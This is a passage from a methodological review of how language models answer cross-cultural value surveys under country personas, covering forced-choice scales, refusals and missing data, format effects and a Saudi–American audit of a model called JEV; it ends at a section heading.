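Adding one option to a closed question can change whether a model appears to favour some countries. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave models pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of lives in one country or another, and required them to choose. They concluded that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States.

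In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested how forcing a choice affects GPT-4o's answers. They asked the model to compare saving one person from each of two countries, drawn from the 11 in the earlier analysis. One scale had four points, from "Strongly prefer Option A" to "Strongly prefer Option B". The other added "No preference" in the middle. They presented every pair in both orders and ran each comparison three times, for a total of 330 answers per scale.

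When the neutral option was available, GPT-4o chose "No preference" every time, so all 11 countries scored 0.50. Without it, the scores differed and produced a ranking of the countries. Khan and colleagues infer that the ranking depends heavily on the method and is poor evidence of a deep bias.

Part of the difference comes from how the scale is scored. On a four-point scale from 0 to 1, the two mildest answers are scored 0.33 and 0.67. A model with only a slight leaning still has to pick one of them, so a consistent but trivial leaning looks like a gap of a third of the scale. The same leaning can disappear when the scale has a neutral option.

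GPT-4o's neutral answers do not prove that it treats the countries equally in every setting. Training may have taught it to avoid ranking lives by nationality when it can, and a leaning could still affect its answers in a task with no neutral choice. Khan and colleagues also compared one life with one life and averaged the ratings, while Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives and fitted curves to the choices. A "no preference" answer about single lives does not show how GPT-4o would choose between ten lives in one country and fifteen in another.

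This experiment did not give GPT-4o a national persona, but value surveys also mix scales with and without a middle option. Hofstede's five-point questions have one, while the ten-point questions about abortion and homosexuality do not. Rupprecht and colleagues found that larger models shifted towards the middle option when there was one. Two personas might therefore give different answers to a ten-point question and the same answer to a five-point one, even though the model's information about each country has not changed.

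### Naming the country behind an answer

Pandey, Saha and Choudhury respond to these difficulties in *To Generate or Discriminate?* with a method they call inverse socio-demographic prompting. The model identifies which group gave an answer instead of producing the group's answer.

Their reason is that a poor answer from a persona has too many possible causes. The model may be biased, but the prompt wording or sampling settings may also be at fault. Producing an answer is also harder than recognising one, because the model has to choose from far more possible outputs. If a model only has to choose between Egypt and Japan, a program can mark the reply right or wrong, and no one has to score an essay.

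Comparing the two tasks can help explain why a model fails. If it can identify a set of answers as Egyptian but gives different ones when prompted to play an Egyptian, it has at least some of the relevant knowledge, and the problem is probably how the prompt draws it out. If it cannot identify the answers either, missing knowledge becomes a more plausible explanation. However, a model may identify the set from one stereotyped answer even if it has little knowledge of the rest.

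Recognition is also harder when countries resemble each other. Suppose 60% of people in one country and 55% in another call religion very important. If both countries are equally likely at the outset, a model that knows these figures and sees only the answer "very important" should guess the first country, but it will be right only 60 / (60 + 55) = 52% of the time. A researcher therefore can't learn much about the model from a score near 50% without also working out how well a perfectly informed guesser could do. Showing the model answers to many questions at once would raise the best possible score, provided the two countries differ on some of them.

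## What happens when the model refuses, hedges or answers as an AI?

When asked for a number on a scale, a model sometimes doesn't give one, or gives one that describes an AI rather than a person. Researchers have to decide how to handle these replies, and their decision can change a country's score. The examples below come from *LLMs and Cultural Values* by Bulté and Rigouts Terryn.

| Kind of reply | Example | What it becomes in the data |
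|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "As an AI, I don't have personal beliefs or opinions" (GPT-4) | Missing |
| Hedge | "between 5 and 7", or a remark that the matter is too sensitive for a scale | 6 for the range, missing for the remark |
| Unreadable reply | A promise to answer as an Indian person, with no answer after it (GPT-3.5) | Missing |
| Answer as a machine | "I don't require leisure time, so my answer is 4" (GPT-4) | 4 |

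Answers that the model gives as an AI are the easiest to overlook because they count as valid. The leisure question runs from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important). When the prompt didn't ask for any perspective, GPT-4 answered either 1, as a person might, or 4, as a machine. If it gave each answer half the time, its average would be 2.5, which would look like a moderate view even though it never gave a moderate answer.

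Studies also classify these replies differently. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, count any reply that opens with "I'm sorry", "as an AI", "I cannot" or similar as a refusal. Their program would probably have classified GPT-4's leisure answer as a refusal. Wedgwood and colleagues leave hedges out of their coverage figures, while Bulté and Rigouts Terryn record a range as its midpoint. Reply rates from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

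Some newer questionnaires specify whose answer the model should give. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) uses one prompt that asks for a typical human's answer and another that asks for whatever in the model's own working corresponds to the question. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) uses the second kind of prompt and adds that a "thoughtful, hedged answer" is far more useful than a refusal. But the same prompt allows only a single whole number, so a hedge can appear only as a number, perhaps one near the middle, and the researcher cannot tell it from a moderate opinion.

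### How often models give a usable answer

Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that valid replies became more common as the prompt's perspective became more specific. These rates describe older models.

| Prompt | All ten models | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local language, no perspective | 89.7% | 55.2% | 86.6% | 85.7% | 79.8% |
| Local language, "a human" | 92.7% | 75.1% | 89.8% | 70.6% | 96.1% |
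| Local language, nationality | 95.0% | 81.7% | 92.6% | 79.7% | 98.9% |
| English, nationality | 96.6% | 96.4% | 99.8% | 69.5% | 100% |

GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern. Some of its refusals concerned the role itself, such as a reply that it could not accurately emulate the views of a Brazilian person. Its rate of valid answers also varied greatly by language. When asked to reply as a human, it gave a valid answer to every prompt in Hindi but to only 37.6% of those in Russian. Across all models, the rate for that prompt ranged from 88.4% in Russian to 96.9% in Japanese. Changing only the nationality in English prompts had a much smaller effect, with rates between 95.7% and 98.5%.

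The models rarely refused to answer in Tao and colleagues' study of the cultural map. According to Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, only GPT-3.5 Turbo refused, in 2 of 1,070 replies about homosexuality and 30 of 1,070 about abortion. Refusals were rare partly because Tao and colleagues had refined the answer instructions until the models complied.

The newer models that Wedgwood and colleagues tested still leave gaps. Coverage here is the share of questions with a recoverable answer.

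| Model | Language only | User's country | Country persona prompt | Forecasting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.7% | 96.7% | 96.9% | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.5% | 91.6% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.1% | 80.1% | 86.1% | 79.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.1% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 96.3% |

GPT-5.4 and Qwen almost never refused, so most of their missing 3% or so must have another cause. One cause may be the scoring of grouped questions, such as the list of qualities children should learn, where a single unreadable line removes the whole group. Claude's and Gemini's refusals were concentrated in Arabic. Gemini also had smaller clusters in Russian and Hindi, and its refusals came mainly when the prompt named a country.

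These gaps are large enough to affect the ranking of the models. Gemini's narrow lead over GPT-5.4 with the forecasting prompt, 0.075 to 0.073, is calculated only from the questions each model answered. If every missing answer counts as no improvement, Gemini's gain falls to 0.79 × 0.075 = 0.059 and GPT-5.4's to 0.967 × 0.073 = 0.071, which reverses their order. That assumption may understate Gemini's gain, because Gemini refused most often in Arabic, where the forecasts it did give gained 0.121 on average.

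### Do personas cause refusals or prevent them?

In most of the models that Bulté and Rigouts Terryn tested, a persona made a valid reply more likely. But Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues found that personas made a valid reply less likely in 16 open models from 2024 and earlier. They tested 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability on three labelling tasks. When asked to rate how offensive a text was, Gemma 2 9B refused 13.2% of prompts with a persona and almost none without one.

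Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this disagreement. Value surveys collect opinions. A model may respond that it has none, but a persona lets it answer as someone who does. Labelling a text requires no personal beliefs, so the persona mostly adds a sensitive identity to the prompt. Refusals averaged 14.7% on offensiveness tasks but 1.4% when the model judged whether one sentence followed from another.

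Refusal rates also differed by persona, averaging 14.7% for a Black persona and 4.2% for an able-bodied one on the offensiveness and politeness tasks. Newer Llama and Qwen models refused far less than older ones, but Gemma 2 refused more than the first Gemma. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues did not test nationalities, so their results don't show whether an Egyptian persona would produce more refusals than a Dutch one.

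*Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (2024) reports different refusal rates even for personas with similar meanings. *A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?* (2024) quotes a refusal made in character, which a program searching only for "as an AI" would miss. It began "As a transgender man, I don't have personal opinions or knowledge".

### The sentence that heads off the disclaimer

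Bulté and Rigouts Terryn left their opening sentence, "I know you are an AI without personal preferences or experiences", out of the prompt that requested no perspective. The rise from 89.7% with that prompt to 92.7% with the "a human" prompt therefore reflects both the added sentence and the request to reply as a human. The further rise to 95.0% when the prompt specified a nationality is a cleaner comparison, because the "a human" and nationality prompts both contain the sentence.

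The sentence may also change the answers. It tells the model that it has no preferences, but the next sentence asks it to reply as someone who does, such as a Turkish person. A model might resolve this contradiction by choosing a neutral number. Average answers fell near the middle of the scale on 23 of the 63 survey items, but every human and national prompt included the sentence, so the study cannot show whether the sentence contributed.

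Alternatively, the sentence may turn refusals into numbers without giving the model any better basis for choosing them. The valid reply rate would rise, but the additional answers might be weak evidence about Turkey. Running each national prompt with and without the sentence would show how many valid replies it adds and whether it changes the answers the model already gives without it. The translations would also need checking, since a polite request in one language may read as an order in another.

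### Why the gaps are not random

Dropping missing replies leaves fewer answers to average but doesn't bias the average, provided that whether a reply is missing is unrelated to what the answer would have been. This condition rarely holds when a model refuses to answer a question about values.

In the experiment by Nguyen and Ahmad, Llama 3.1 8B gave no usable answer about homosexuality or abortion under any of the thirty prompts. AceGPT-7B, the model built for Arabic, gave none about national pride. Neither model could be placed on the cultural map, which requires answers to all ten questions. Nguyen and Ahmad call these refusals "ideologically targeted" and argue that safety training blocks answers to the questions on which countries differ most.

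Their explanation fits Llama better than AceGPT. The prompt asked AceGPT how proud it was "to be your nationality" after describing it as a human being with no nationality, so the question had no sensible answer. The Bulté and Rigouts Terryn data fit this reading. Valid replies about national pride rose from 78.9% for "a human" to 83.6% with a nationality in the local language and 96.1% with a nationality in English. AceGPT also gave a usable answer to the harmless question about happiness under only 6 of the 30 prompts. Nguyen and Ahmad count as a refusal any reply their program could not read, so some of AceGPT's refusals may have been garbled replies.

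Some of the refusals were not absolute. Nguyen and Ahmad ran the thirty prompts at temperature 0. When they repeated one prompt ten times at temperature 1, AceGPT answered the question about national pride five times and Llama answered the one about homosexuality three times, though Llama still never answered the one about abortion.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies about homosexuality are the clearest evidence that whether an answer is missing depends on what it would have been. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found that 36% of replies were valid for both India and Iran, 44% for Egypt, and 100% for Germany, Japan and the United States. Each rate covers 36 replies, 12 of them to English prompts. The model answered every English prompt, so all the invalid replies were among the 24 to prompts in other languages.

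| Language and country | Valid replies to local-language prompts, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Hindi, India | 1 |
| Farsi, Iran | 1 |
| Arabic, Egypt | 4 |
| Turkish, Turkey | 9 |
| Chinese, China | 15 |
| Russian, Russia | 23 |
| German, Japanese, Dutch and Portuguese | 24 each |

The five countries with the most missing replies are also the five whose personas, averaged over all the models, rated homosexuality least justifiable when prompted in the local language. Claude was therefore most likely to skip the question for countries where a low rating was expected. Naming India in an English prompt caused no refusals, so the language, or the language together with the topic, triggered them.

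Little of this shows in the overall results. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn discarded a combination of model, question, country and prompt only if all twelve runs failed, so a country's result for a given combination could be based on a single valid reply. They discarded 147 combinations, 36 of them for Iran and 2 for Japan.

Some refusals express an opinion. When asked in Dutch whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude 3.5 Haiku replied that it is a natural orientation, that nobody should judge it in those terms and that people have the right to love whom they want. Most readers would place that view near 10, but the reply contained no number, so it became missing data. Dropping it lowers the average, while dropping a refusal that reflects a low answer raises it. A researcher who knows only the number of missing replies can't tell which way they bias the result.

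Human surveys have selective gaps as well. The World Values Survey did not ask Egyptians about homosexuality, which is de facto illegal there, so it has no human figure to compare with the Egyptian persona's answer. When people decline a question, researchers often exclude those responses. Wedgwood and colleagues compute each country's shares from substantive answers only. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) drops "Don't know" and "Refused", rescales the rest to 100%, and leaves giving the model an option to abstain for future work. If 40% of people say yes, 20% say no and 40% don't know, the rescaled figures are 67% yes and 33% no. Comparing a persona with these figures doesn't measure whether it answers "don't know" as often as people do.

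### Four ways to treat a missing answer

Suppose a researcher puts a ten-point question to the same country persona 100 times. The model gives 60 usable answers, which average 8, and refuses 40 times. The full average would be

average = 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × r

where r is the average that the 40 missing answers would have had. Nobody knows r, and each treatment puts something in its place.

| Treatment | Value of r | Average |
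|---|---|---|
| Drop the refusals | 8 | 8.0 |
| Fill in the midpoint | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| Assume the lowest possible answers | 1 | 5.2 |
| Assume the highest possible answers | 10 | 8.8 |

Compared with a second country's persona that always answers and averages 7.5, the first country's persona scores half a point higher if the refusals are dropped and half a point lower if they are replaced with the midpoint. The possible difference between the countries runs from −2.3 to 1.3, so these data are not enough to tell which country scores higher.

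Dropping refused or unreadable answers is the usual choice, and it assumes that they would have averaged the same as the rest. This is reasonable for scattered unreadable replies but a poor assumption for Claude's answers in Hindi, where one reply would have to represent 23 others.

**Imputing** means filling in missing values. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the purpose of imputation as getting roughly unbiased estimates, with a margin of error that includes the uncertainty caused by the missing values. Entering the midpoint 40 times does neither, because it pulls the average towards the centre and makes the answers look more alike than they are. Nguyen and Ahmad tried it on AceGPT's missing answer about national pride, only as an illustration. This placed the model near East Asian and Eastern European countries, with no Middle Eastern or North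 African country nearby. They rejected the method because it creates a false impression of stability.

On Hofstede's questionnaire, the midpoint can erase a country difference. Models often give no direct answer to questions about health or nervousness, and Zhong and colleagues filled in a neutral 3 out of 5 for such questions. Hofstede's score for uncertainty avoidance, which measures how threatening people find ambiguity, is

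uncertainty avoidance = 40 × (item 18 − item 15) + 25 × (item 21 − item 24) + a constant

where item 18 is health and item 15 is nervousness. If both get a 3, the first and more heavily weighted term is zero for every country, and any difference has to come from two questions about managers and company rules. A more careful imputation would predict each missing answer from related ones and repeat the prediction several times to show the uncertainty. It would still need evidence that refused answers follow the same pattern as given ones.

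**Rewording until the model answers** replaces missing answers with real replies, but to a different question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have given a full set of Indian answers about homosexuality if the researchers had used only English, but the Indian respondents interviewed in Hindi had answered a Hindi question. A new wording can also hide refusals, as Nguyen and Ahmad's question about "the role of God" hid AceGPT's. If a researcher rewords a question for only one country, any difference between countries may come from the wording. Using the new wording for every country avoids this, but the question then matches the human survey less closely.

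**Reporting refusal as a result** requires no guess about r. Nguyen and Ahmad did this by leaving a model's spread undefined when it gave fewer than two usable answers, because a spread of zero would have made a model that always refuses look perfectly reliable. As a result, two models have no map position, and the finding that every placed model leans towards self-expression applies only to the models that answered.

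Refusal rates are most useful when reported separately for each question, country and language. An overall rate of 93.5% valid replies doesn't show that only one reply in 24 was valid for a particular question in Hindi. Separate rates also show how much the missing answers could change the average, because the gap between the lowest and highest possible averages is the share of answers missing times the range of the scale. On a ten-point scale, where the lowest and highest answers are nine points apart, that gap is about 0.3 points with 3% of answers missing, 1.9 with 21% missing and 8.6 with 23 of 24 missing.

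## Do the differences between countries survive a change of format?

When two country personas answer in the same format, changing that format affects the difference between them only if it shifts one persona's answer more than the other's. Any shift they share cancels out, as it did for paraphrases in Helm and Priebe's statistical model.

### Shifts that cancel and shifts that do not

Researchers can write each answer as a sum:

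answer = overall mean + country effect + format effect + country-by-format interaction + noise

The overall mean is the average answer across all countries and formats. The country effect is how far one country's persona answers, averaged over the formats, are from that mean. The format effect is how far the answers in one format, averaged over the countries, are from it. The interaction is how much a format's effect on one country's answers differs from its average effect across countries. Noise is the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt.

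When a researcher subtracts the Japanese answer from the Egyptian one in the same format, the overall mean and the format effect drop out:

country difference = difference in country effects + difference in interactions + noise

Suppose two personas rate the importance of God from 1 to 10, and there is no interaction:

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian persona | 9 | 7 |
| Japanese persona | 5 | 3 |
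| Country difference | 4 | 4 |

Format B lowers both answers by two points, which is a large format effect, and the country difference stays at 4. With an interaction, the numbers might look like this:

| | Format A | Format B |
|---|---|---|
| Egyptian persona | 8 | 6 |
| Japanese persona | 4 | 5 |
| Country difference | 4 | 1 |

In this example, format B lowers the average answer by only half a point, but it reduces the country difference from 4 to 1. The difference averages 2.5 across the two formats, and the interaction adds 1.5 in format A and subtracts 1.5 in format B. A researcher can therefore learn very little from the size of a format effect about whether the country difference will survive a change of format.

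Format and country can interact even if the format biases answers equally in every country. If the bias adds two points, a Japanese answer rises from 4 to 6, but an Egyptian answer of 9 can rise only to 10, the top of the scale, so the difference falls from 5 to 4. Position bias also shrinks the difference. Egypt stays above Japan in both cases, but a wording that is sensitive in only one of the countries could reverse the order, so whether a difference keeps its direction and whether it keeps its size are separate questions.

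Several runs of each combination of country and format are needed to tell an interaction between the two from noise. With only one reply per combination, a chance change in the Egyptian answer looks the same as an interaction.

### Format effects larger than the gap between countries

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell gave five models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, all with four-point scales. The models, which include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old. All five changed their answers significantly when the researchers reversed the scale or asked for the text of an option instead of its number. The shifts were often larger than the standard deviation between the answers of people in 15 countries, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

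The benchmark of 0.114 is low. One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so a model exceeds the benchmark if it moves one step in the same direction on slightly more than a third of the questions. Two countries picked at random would typically be about √2 × 0.114 = 0.16 apart, or half a step. National averages lie close together even on questions that divide people within each country.

The shifts may also be larger than reported. The printed formula multiplies each format's average by that format's share of the answers before subtracting, which gives half the actual difference when the two formats are equally common. Elsewhere Khan and colleagues describe the measure as a plain difference between averages, so it is unclear which calculation they used.

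None of these prompts named a country, so the experiment measured only the part of the format effect that cancels when a researcher compares two personas in the same format. That part is still a serious problem for anyone who compares a model's answers with human ones, or with a study that used another format. But the experiment can't show whether the difference between an Egyptian and a Japanese persona would change with the format. Nguyen and Ahmad's noise-to-signal ratio has the same limit, since it compares models with one another.

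Khan and colleagues also looked for values in the models' decisions. GPT-4o rewrote job applicants' cover letters in two contrasting tones for each of Hofstede's dimensions, such as individualist and collectivist. The models then rated 100 pairs of letters per dimension. On a scale from −1 to 1, asking for reasons changed the average preference by 0.770 for long-term orientation and by 0.015 for power distance. An effect this uneven across dimensions would distort the profile of any single country. It could still cancel out when two countries are compared on the same dimension, but this task had no national personas either, so it did not test that.

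One change in the hiring task altered the prompt's content as well as its format. The models played a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant, and Khan and colleagues expected all three roles to produce the same views. But only the manager's prompt mentioned an organisation "focused on improvement and progress". The role mattered most for long-term orientation (0.367), on which such an employer might reasonably have a preference.

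### How far a persona lies from its country

A third experiment did use national personas. The models had to imagine being a person from one of the 15 countries and convince readers that a typical person from there had chosen the answers. A second prompt, optimised by a program, added examples of real answers. Khan and colleagues treated each set of answers as a point and measured the straight-line distances between points. On average, a model's answers were 6.14 times as far from a country's answers as two countries' answers were from each other. With the optimised prompt, the ratio was 1.94. They conclude that people in other countries are a better guide to a country's views than a model playing one of its citizens.

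The comparison is probably unfair to the models. At temperature 0, a model gives one option per question, so its answer is nearly always 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. GlobalOpinionQA records the share of a country's people who chose each option, and Khan and colleagues do not explain how they turned those shares into one number. If they took the average, a real citizen's answers would also look far from their own country's.

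When answers split 20%, 30%, 30% and 20% over four options, as in the earlier example, the average is 0.5 and a citizen picked at random is typically 0.34 away from it. Two countries are typically 0.16 apart, so this citizen's ratio is 0.34 / 0.16, or about 2.1. The optimised prompt did slightly better.

A format effect shared by all personas would also raise the ratio. If every persona answered exactly 0.3 above its own country's average on every question, the differences between personas would exactly match the differences between countries. Each persona's ratio to its own country would still be about 1.9, because the test measures where each persona's answers fall rather than how personas differ from one another.

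Neither point explains the ratio of 6.14. Multiplying it by 0.16 gives a typical distance of 0.98 per question, almost the whole length of the scale. Even if 0.114 is itself the typical distance between two countries, the result is 0.70, which would require the models to pick the option furthest from public opinion on nearly every question. It seems more likely that the study coded human and model answers differently, but the published details are not sufficient to confirm this.

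### When the match with a country is stable

Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025), in *Rethinking AI cultural alignment*, varied both the country and the format. They told GPT-4o to "respond as someone from [country] would" and asked it 72 two-option questions from GlobalOpinionQA in three formats. In the open-ended format, GPT-4o wrote responses to scenarios such as a radio interview or a blog post, and GPT-4 then classified them. A higher score means that the distribution of GPT-4o's answers more closely matches that of the country's people.

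| | Number only | Reasons, then a choice | Open-ended scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Japan | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| China | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| India | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Gap, United States and India | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Gap, United States and China | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

Asking for reasons raised all four countries' scores by similar amounts. The United States, Japan and India each gained 0.05, so the gaps between them did not change. China gained 0.08, but each score has a margin of error of about 0.05, so the extra 0.03 could be chance. The scenario scores are less certain, because GPT-4 could not classify 29% of the American texts and 40% of the Chinese ones.

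Stable scores do not guarantee stable answers, however. The American and Japanese personas have the same score in every format, but that does not mean they gave the same answers. A change of format could shift both personas' answers to a dozen questions without changing either score, if the shifts went in opposite directions and cancelled out.

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* also tests whether changing the prompt affects how well models match each country. Liu, Kaneko and Chu asked eight models to estimate what percentage of people would choose each option, and scored the estimates against people's answers in 66 countries and regions. They then shuffled the options, cut the worked examples in the prompt from five to three, or changed the percentages in those examples. The correlations between the countries' scores before and after each change ranged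 from 0.966 to 0.998. For GPT-5, the newest model, all three were about 0.997 or 0.998.

These checks appear to use the study's default prompt, which asks how "humans may respond" and names no country. If so, the model produces one set of estimates in each format, and all the variation between countries comes from the human data. The result is good evidence that a model's baseline answers stay closest to the same countries when the format changes, but it is not evidence about personas.

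Pearson's correlation can also stay high when the scores and the gaps between countries change. If three countries score 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 with one prompt and 0.80, 0.775 and 0.75 with another, the correlation is 1, although every score has fallen and the gaps have halved.

The same study includes a small test with personas, because Liu and colleagues ran their country persona prompts in both English and the local language. With GPT-4, the German persona's score exceeded the Chinese persona's by 0.049 in English and by 0.022 in the local languages, so switching languages more than halved the gap. With GPT-5, the gap was 0.018 in English and 0.015 in the local languages. Two countries are too few to show that switching languages generally changes the gap between countries less in newer models.

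Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, looked at agreement instead. They asked ten models World Values Survey questions about ten countries, using six prompts that ranged from asking "How would someone from..." to telling the model to play a citizen. They treated each pairing of model and prompt as one respondent and compared the level of agreement among these respondents with the level among people in the country.

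The wording of the prompt seemed to matter less than the kind of country, but it mattered more for five ethnically uniform countries, including Japan and Germany, than for five diverse ones, including Malaysia and Peru. This is a country-by-format interaction, although it affects the strength of agreement and not the answers themselves. The two groups differed most clearly on questions labelled happiness and well-being, which ask how often a family has gone without food, medicine or shelter, and so cover experiences more than values.

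### Why published Hofstede scores cannot serve as targets

Studying the differences between countries rather than their positions on the scale is especially important with Hofstede's questionnaire. Researchers choose the constant at the end of each scoring formula themselves, and the constants used for the published scores are not public, so Bulté and Rigouts Terryn consider it impossible to compare absolute scores.

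Suppose a Saudi persona scores 10 on indulgence and an American persona scores 53 before the researcher adds the constant. The published scores are 52 for Saudi Arabia and 68 for the United States.

| Constant | Saudi persona | American persona | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 68 | The American persona is exact, the Saudi one 27 points too low |
| 42 | 52 | 95 | The Saudi persona is exact, the American one 27 points too high |

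Which persona looks wrong depends on the constant chosen, but the gap between the personas is 43 points in both rows. The gap in the published scores is only 16 points, so a researcher can safely conclude that the personas exaggerate the difference. The constant behaves like a format effect that all countries share.

Human samples show the same pattern. Hofstede wrote in a 2013 article that new groups of respondents usually reproduce the differences between countries but should not be expected to reproduce the published scores. His example was a study of Arab students at a university in the United Arab Emirates. The researchers were surprised that the students' scores did not match those of IBM employees in the Arab world around 1970, and Hofstede replied that the two groups were never comparable.

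The constants also affect comparisons within one country, because each dimension has its own constant and the order of a persona's six scores depends on which constants the researcher picks. Kabir and colleagues compared that order with the published one when they tested closed questions against prose, so other constants could change their Hofstede correlations. Ranking several countries on a single dimension avoids the problem.

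### Two nationalities in eight request designs

*Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether a country difference survives a change of format. It studies JEV, a model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. JEV takes a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each option. It never writes text, so it cannot refuse or hedge in words.

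Asseri and Asseri gave JEV the 24 questions of the Values Survey Module with 12 Saudi and 12 American personas, matched in pairs such as a young Saudi woman and a young American woman. They also asked the questions without a persona. They used English and Arabic and eight request designs, and repeated each combination 30 times, which produced 288,000 answers.

For each dimension they subtracted the American score from the Saudi one, which removes the constants. This gives a list of six differences, d, to set against the list of published differences, h. They then computed

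share = (d · h) / (length of h)²

discrepancy = length of (d − h) / length of h

where d · h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and the length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squares. The share measures how far JEV moved in the published direction, and 100% is the full distance. The discrepancy also counts movement in wrong directions. It is 0% for a perfect copy of the published differences and 100% for a model whose Saudi and American personas answer identically.

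| Request design | Share, English | Share, Arabic | Discrepancy, English | Discrepancy, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona in a data field, as TypeSafe recommends | 87.1% | 62.0% | 62.3% | 59.9% |
| Chat-style prompt | 103.5% | 70.2% | 68.2% | 74.1% |
| Chat-style, no answer instruction | 101.3% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 71.3% |
| Chat-style, options as ordered levels | 106.8% | 69.4% | 73.5% | 71.8% |
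| Chat-style, ordered levels reversed | 99.8% | 72.2% | 68.1% | 63.9% |
| "Which answer would they choose?" | 89.1% | 42.1% | 57.7% | 71.2% |
| Chat-style, all 24 questions in one request | 103.8% | 69.9% | 68.4% | 74.4% |
| Chat-style, instruction in the other language | 97.2% | 71.6% | 60.2% | 72.6% |

The overall difference between countries kept its direction in all eight designs and both languages. Its size varied, particularly in Arabic, where the largest share was 1.7 times the smallest. Chance can explain little of this variation, because JEV gave almost identical answers when Asseri and Asseri repeated a request. Design and country therefore interact, meaning that the size of the country difference depends on the design.

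Reversing the levels, which caused large problems in older models, changed the share by only 7 points in English and 3 in Arabic. Asking which answer the respondent would choose, which resembles a forecasting prompt, gave the lowest discrepancy in English and by far the smallest share in Arabic.

A design can have a high share and still match poorly overall. The design with the largest English share, 106.8%, also had the largest English discrepancy. Across all designs, the discrepancy ranged from 58% to 74%, so JEV was only about a quarter to two fifths better than a model that ignored nationality.

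| Saudi minus American score | Published | Recommended design, English | Chat-style, English | Chat-style, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | +55 | +36.8 | +44.9 | +23.4 |
| Individualism | −66 | −73.6 | −80.0 | −57.9 |
| Masculinity | −2 | +9.6 | +1.4 | +8.4 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | +34 | +15.5 | +23.7 | +8.4 |
| Long-term orientation | +10 | −33.0 | −31.7 | −16.7 |
| Indulgence | −16 | −43.2 | −60.6 | −64.4 |

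Long-term orientation alone accounts for more than half of the squared discrepancy in the recommended English design. JEV's Saudi personas gave more weight to doing a service to a friend and expressed more national pride, and the formula counts both as signs of a short-term outlook. The resulting country difference was the reverse of the human one in every design and both languages, so a difference can be consistent across formats and still contradict the human figures.

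The human scores may be inaccurate too. The published Saudi and American scores come from different kinds of respondents in different periods, and Gerlach and Eriksson found only weak agreement between new and published scores on the three dimensions they tested. Asseri and Asseri use the published scores as a benchmark for direction and rough size, not as the truth about Saudis and Americans.

### Where the direction gives way

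The order of the countries was unstable on masculinity, where the published score for the United States is only 2 points higher than Saudi Arabia's. In English, JEV put the United States higher in three designs and Saudi Arabia higher in five. Removing the answer instruction from the chat-style prompt reversed the order of the countries, as did reversing the levels. A study that used only one design would have reported one order without showing that other designs could just as easily produce the opposite.

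Differences on single questions are less stable than the overall difference. In English, JEV's Saudi personas scored 0.54 points higher than its American personas on the five-point scale for agreement that employees should never break an organisation's rules. In Arabic, the gap was 0.06 points. The Saudi personas rated being consulted by one's boss as less important than the American personas did in English, but more important in Arabic.

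Asseri and Asseri traced most of the loss in Arabic to the questions. Translating the questions lowered the share by 29.5 points on average, while translating the instruction that introduced the persona lowered it by 3.9, which could be chance. They used a single Arabic translation, so the cause could be the language or that translator's choices. If the Arabic statements differ slightly in meaning from the originals, part of the loss is not a format effect.

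The persona's description also mattered. Adding an age and a gender to the nationality lowered the share from 95.7% to 84.9% in English and from 81.4% to 57.3% in Arabic. Researchers often add such details to make personas more realistic, but here the details weakened the national difference they wanted to measure.

JEV is an unusual model, and the audit leaves out several format changes that matter for other models. The audit contains no free-text answers or refusals. Putting all 24 questions in one request made almost no difference, but JEV answers each question in a request independently, so this result is not evidence about the effect of question order in an ordinary chatbot.

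The choice of countries also made the test easier. The published Saudi and American profiles are 94 points apart, and the change from the smallest to the largest English share is about 19 points along the line between them. Even similar countries would keep their order if interactions shrink in proportion to the difference between the countries, but interactions that stay about the same size could erase a difference of 19 points. Two countries are too few to show which is true, though the reversals on masculinity suggest that interactions do not vanish when the countries are close.

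## Do the answers show that a model has stable values?

In the JEV audit, the difference between the Saudi and American personas on long-term orientation was stable across formats but in the opposite direction from the published human scores. This doesn't show whether the answers reflect the model's own values or its portrayal of Saudis and Americans.

Whether a model has stable values of its own is a separate question from how well it portrays different countries, and a model could do well on either one without the other. A model that answers differently as an Egyptian and as a Japanese person is doing what the researcher requested. The change counts as instability when the request stays the same but the answers change because the researcher reversed the scale, or because the conversation had earlier turned to chess.

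### Why a repeatable answer may measure the wrong thing

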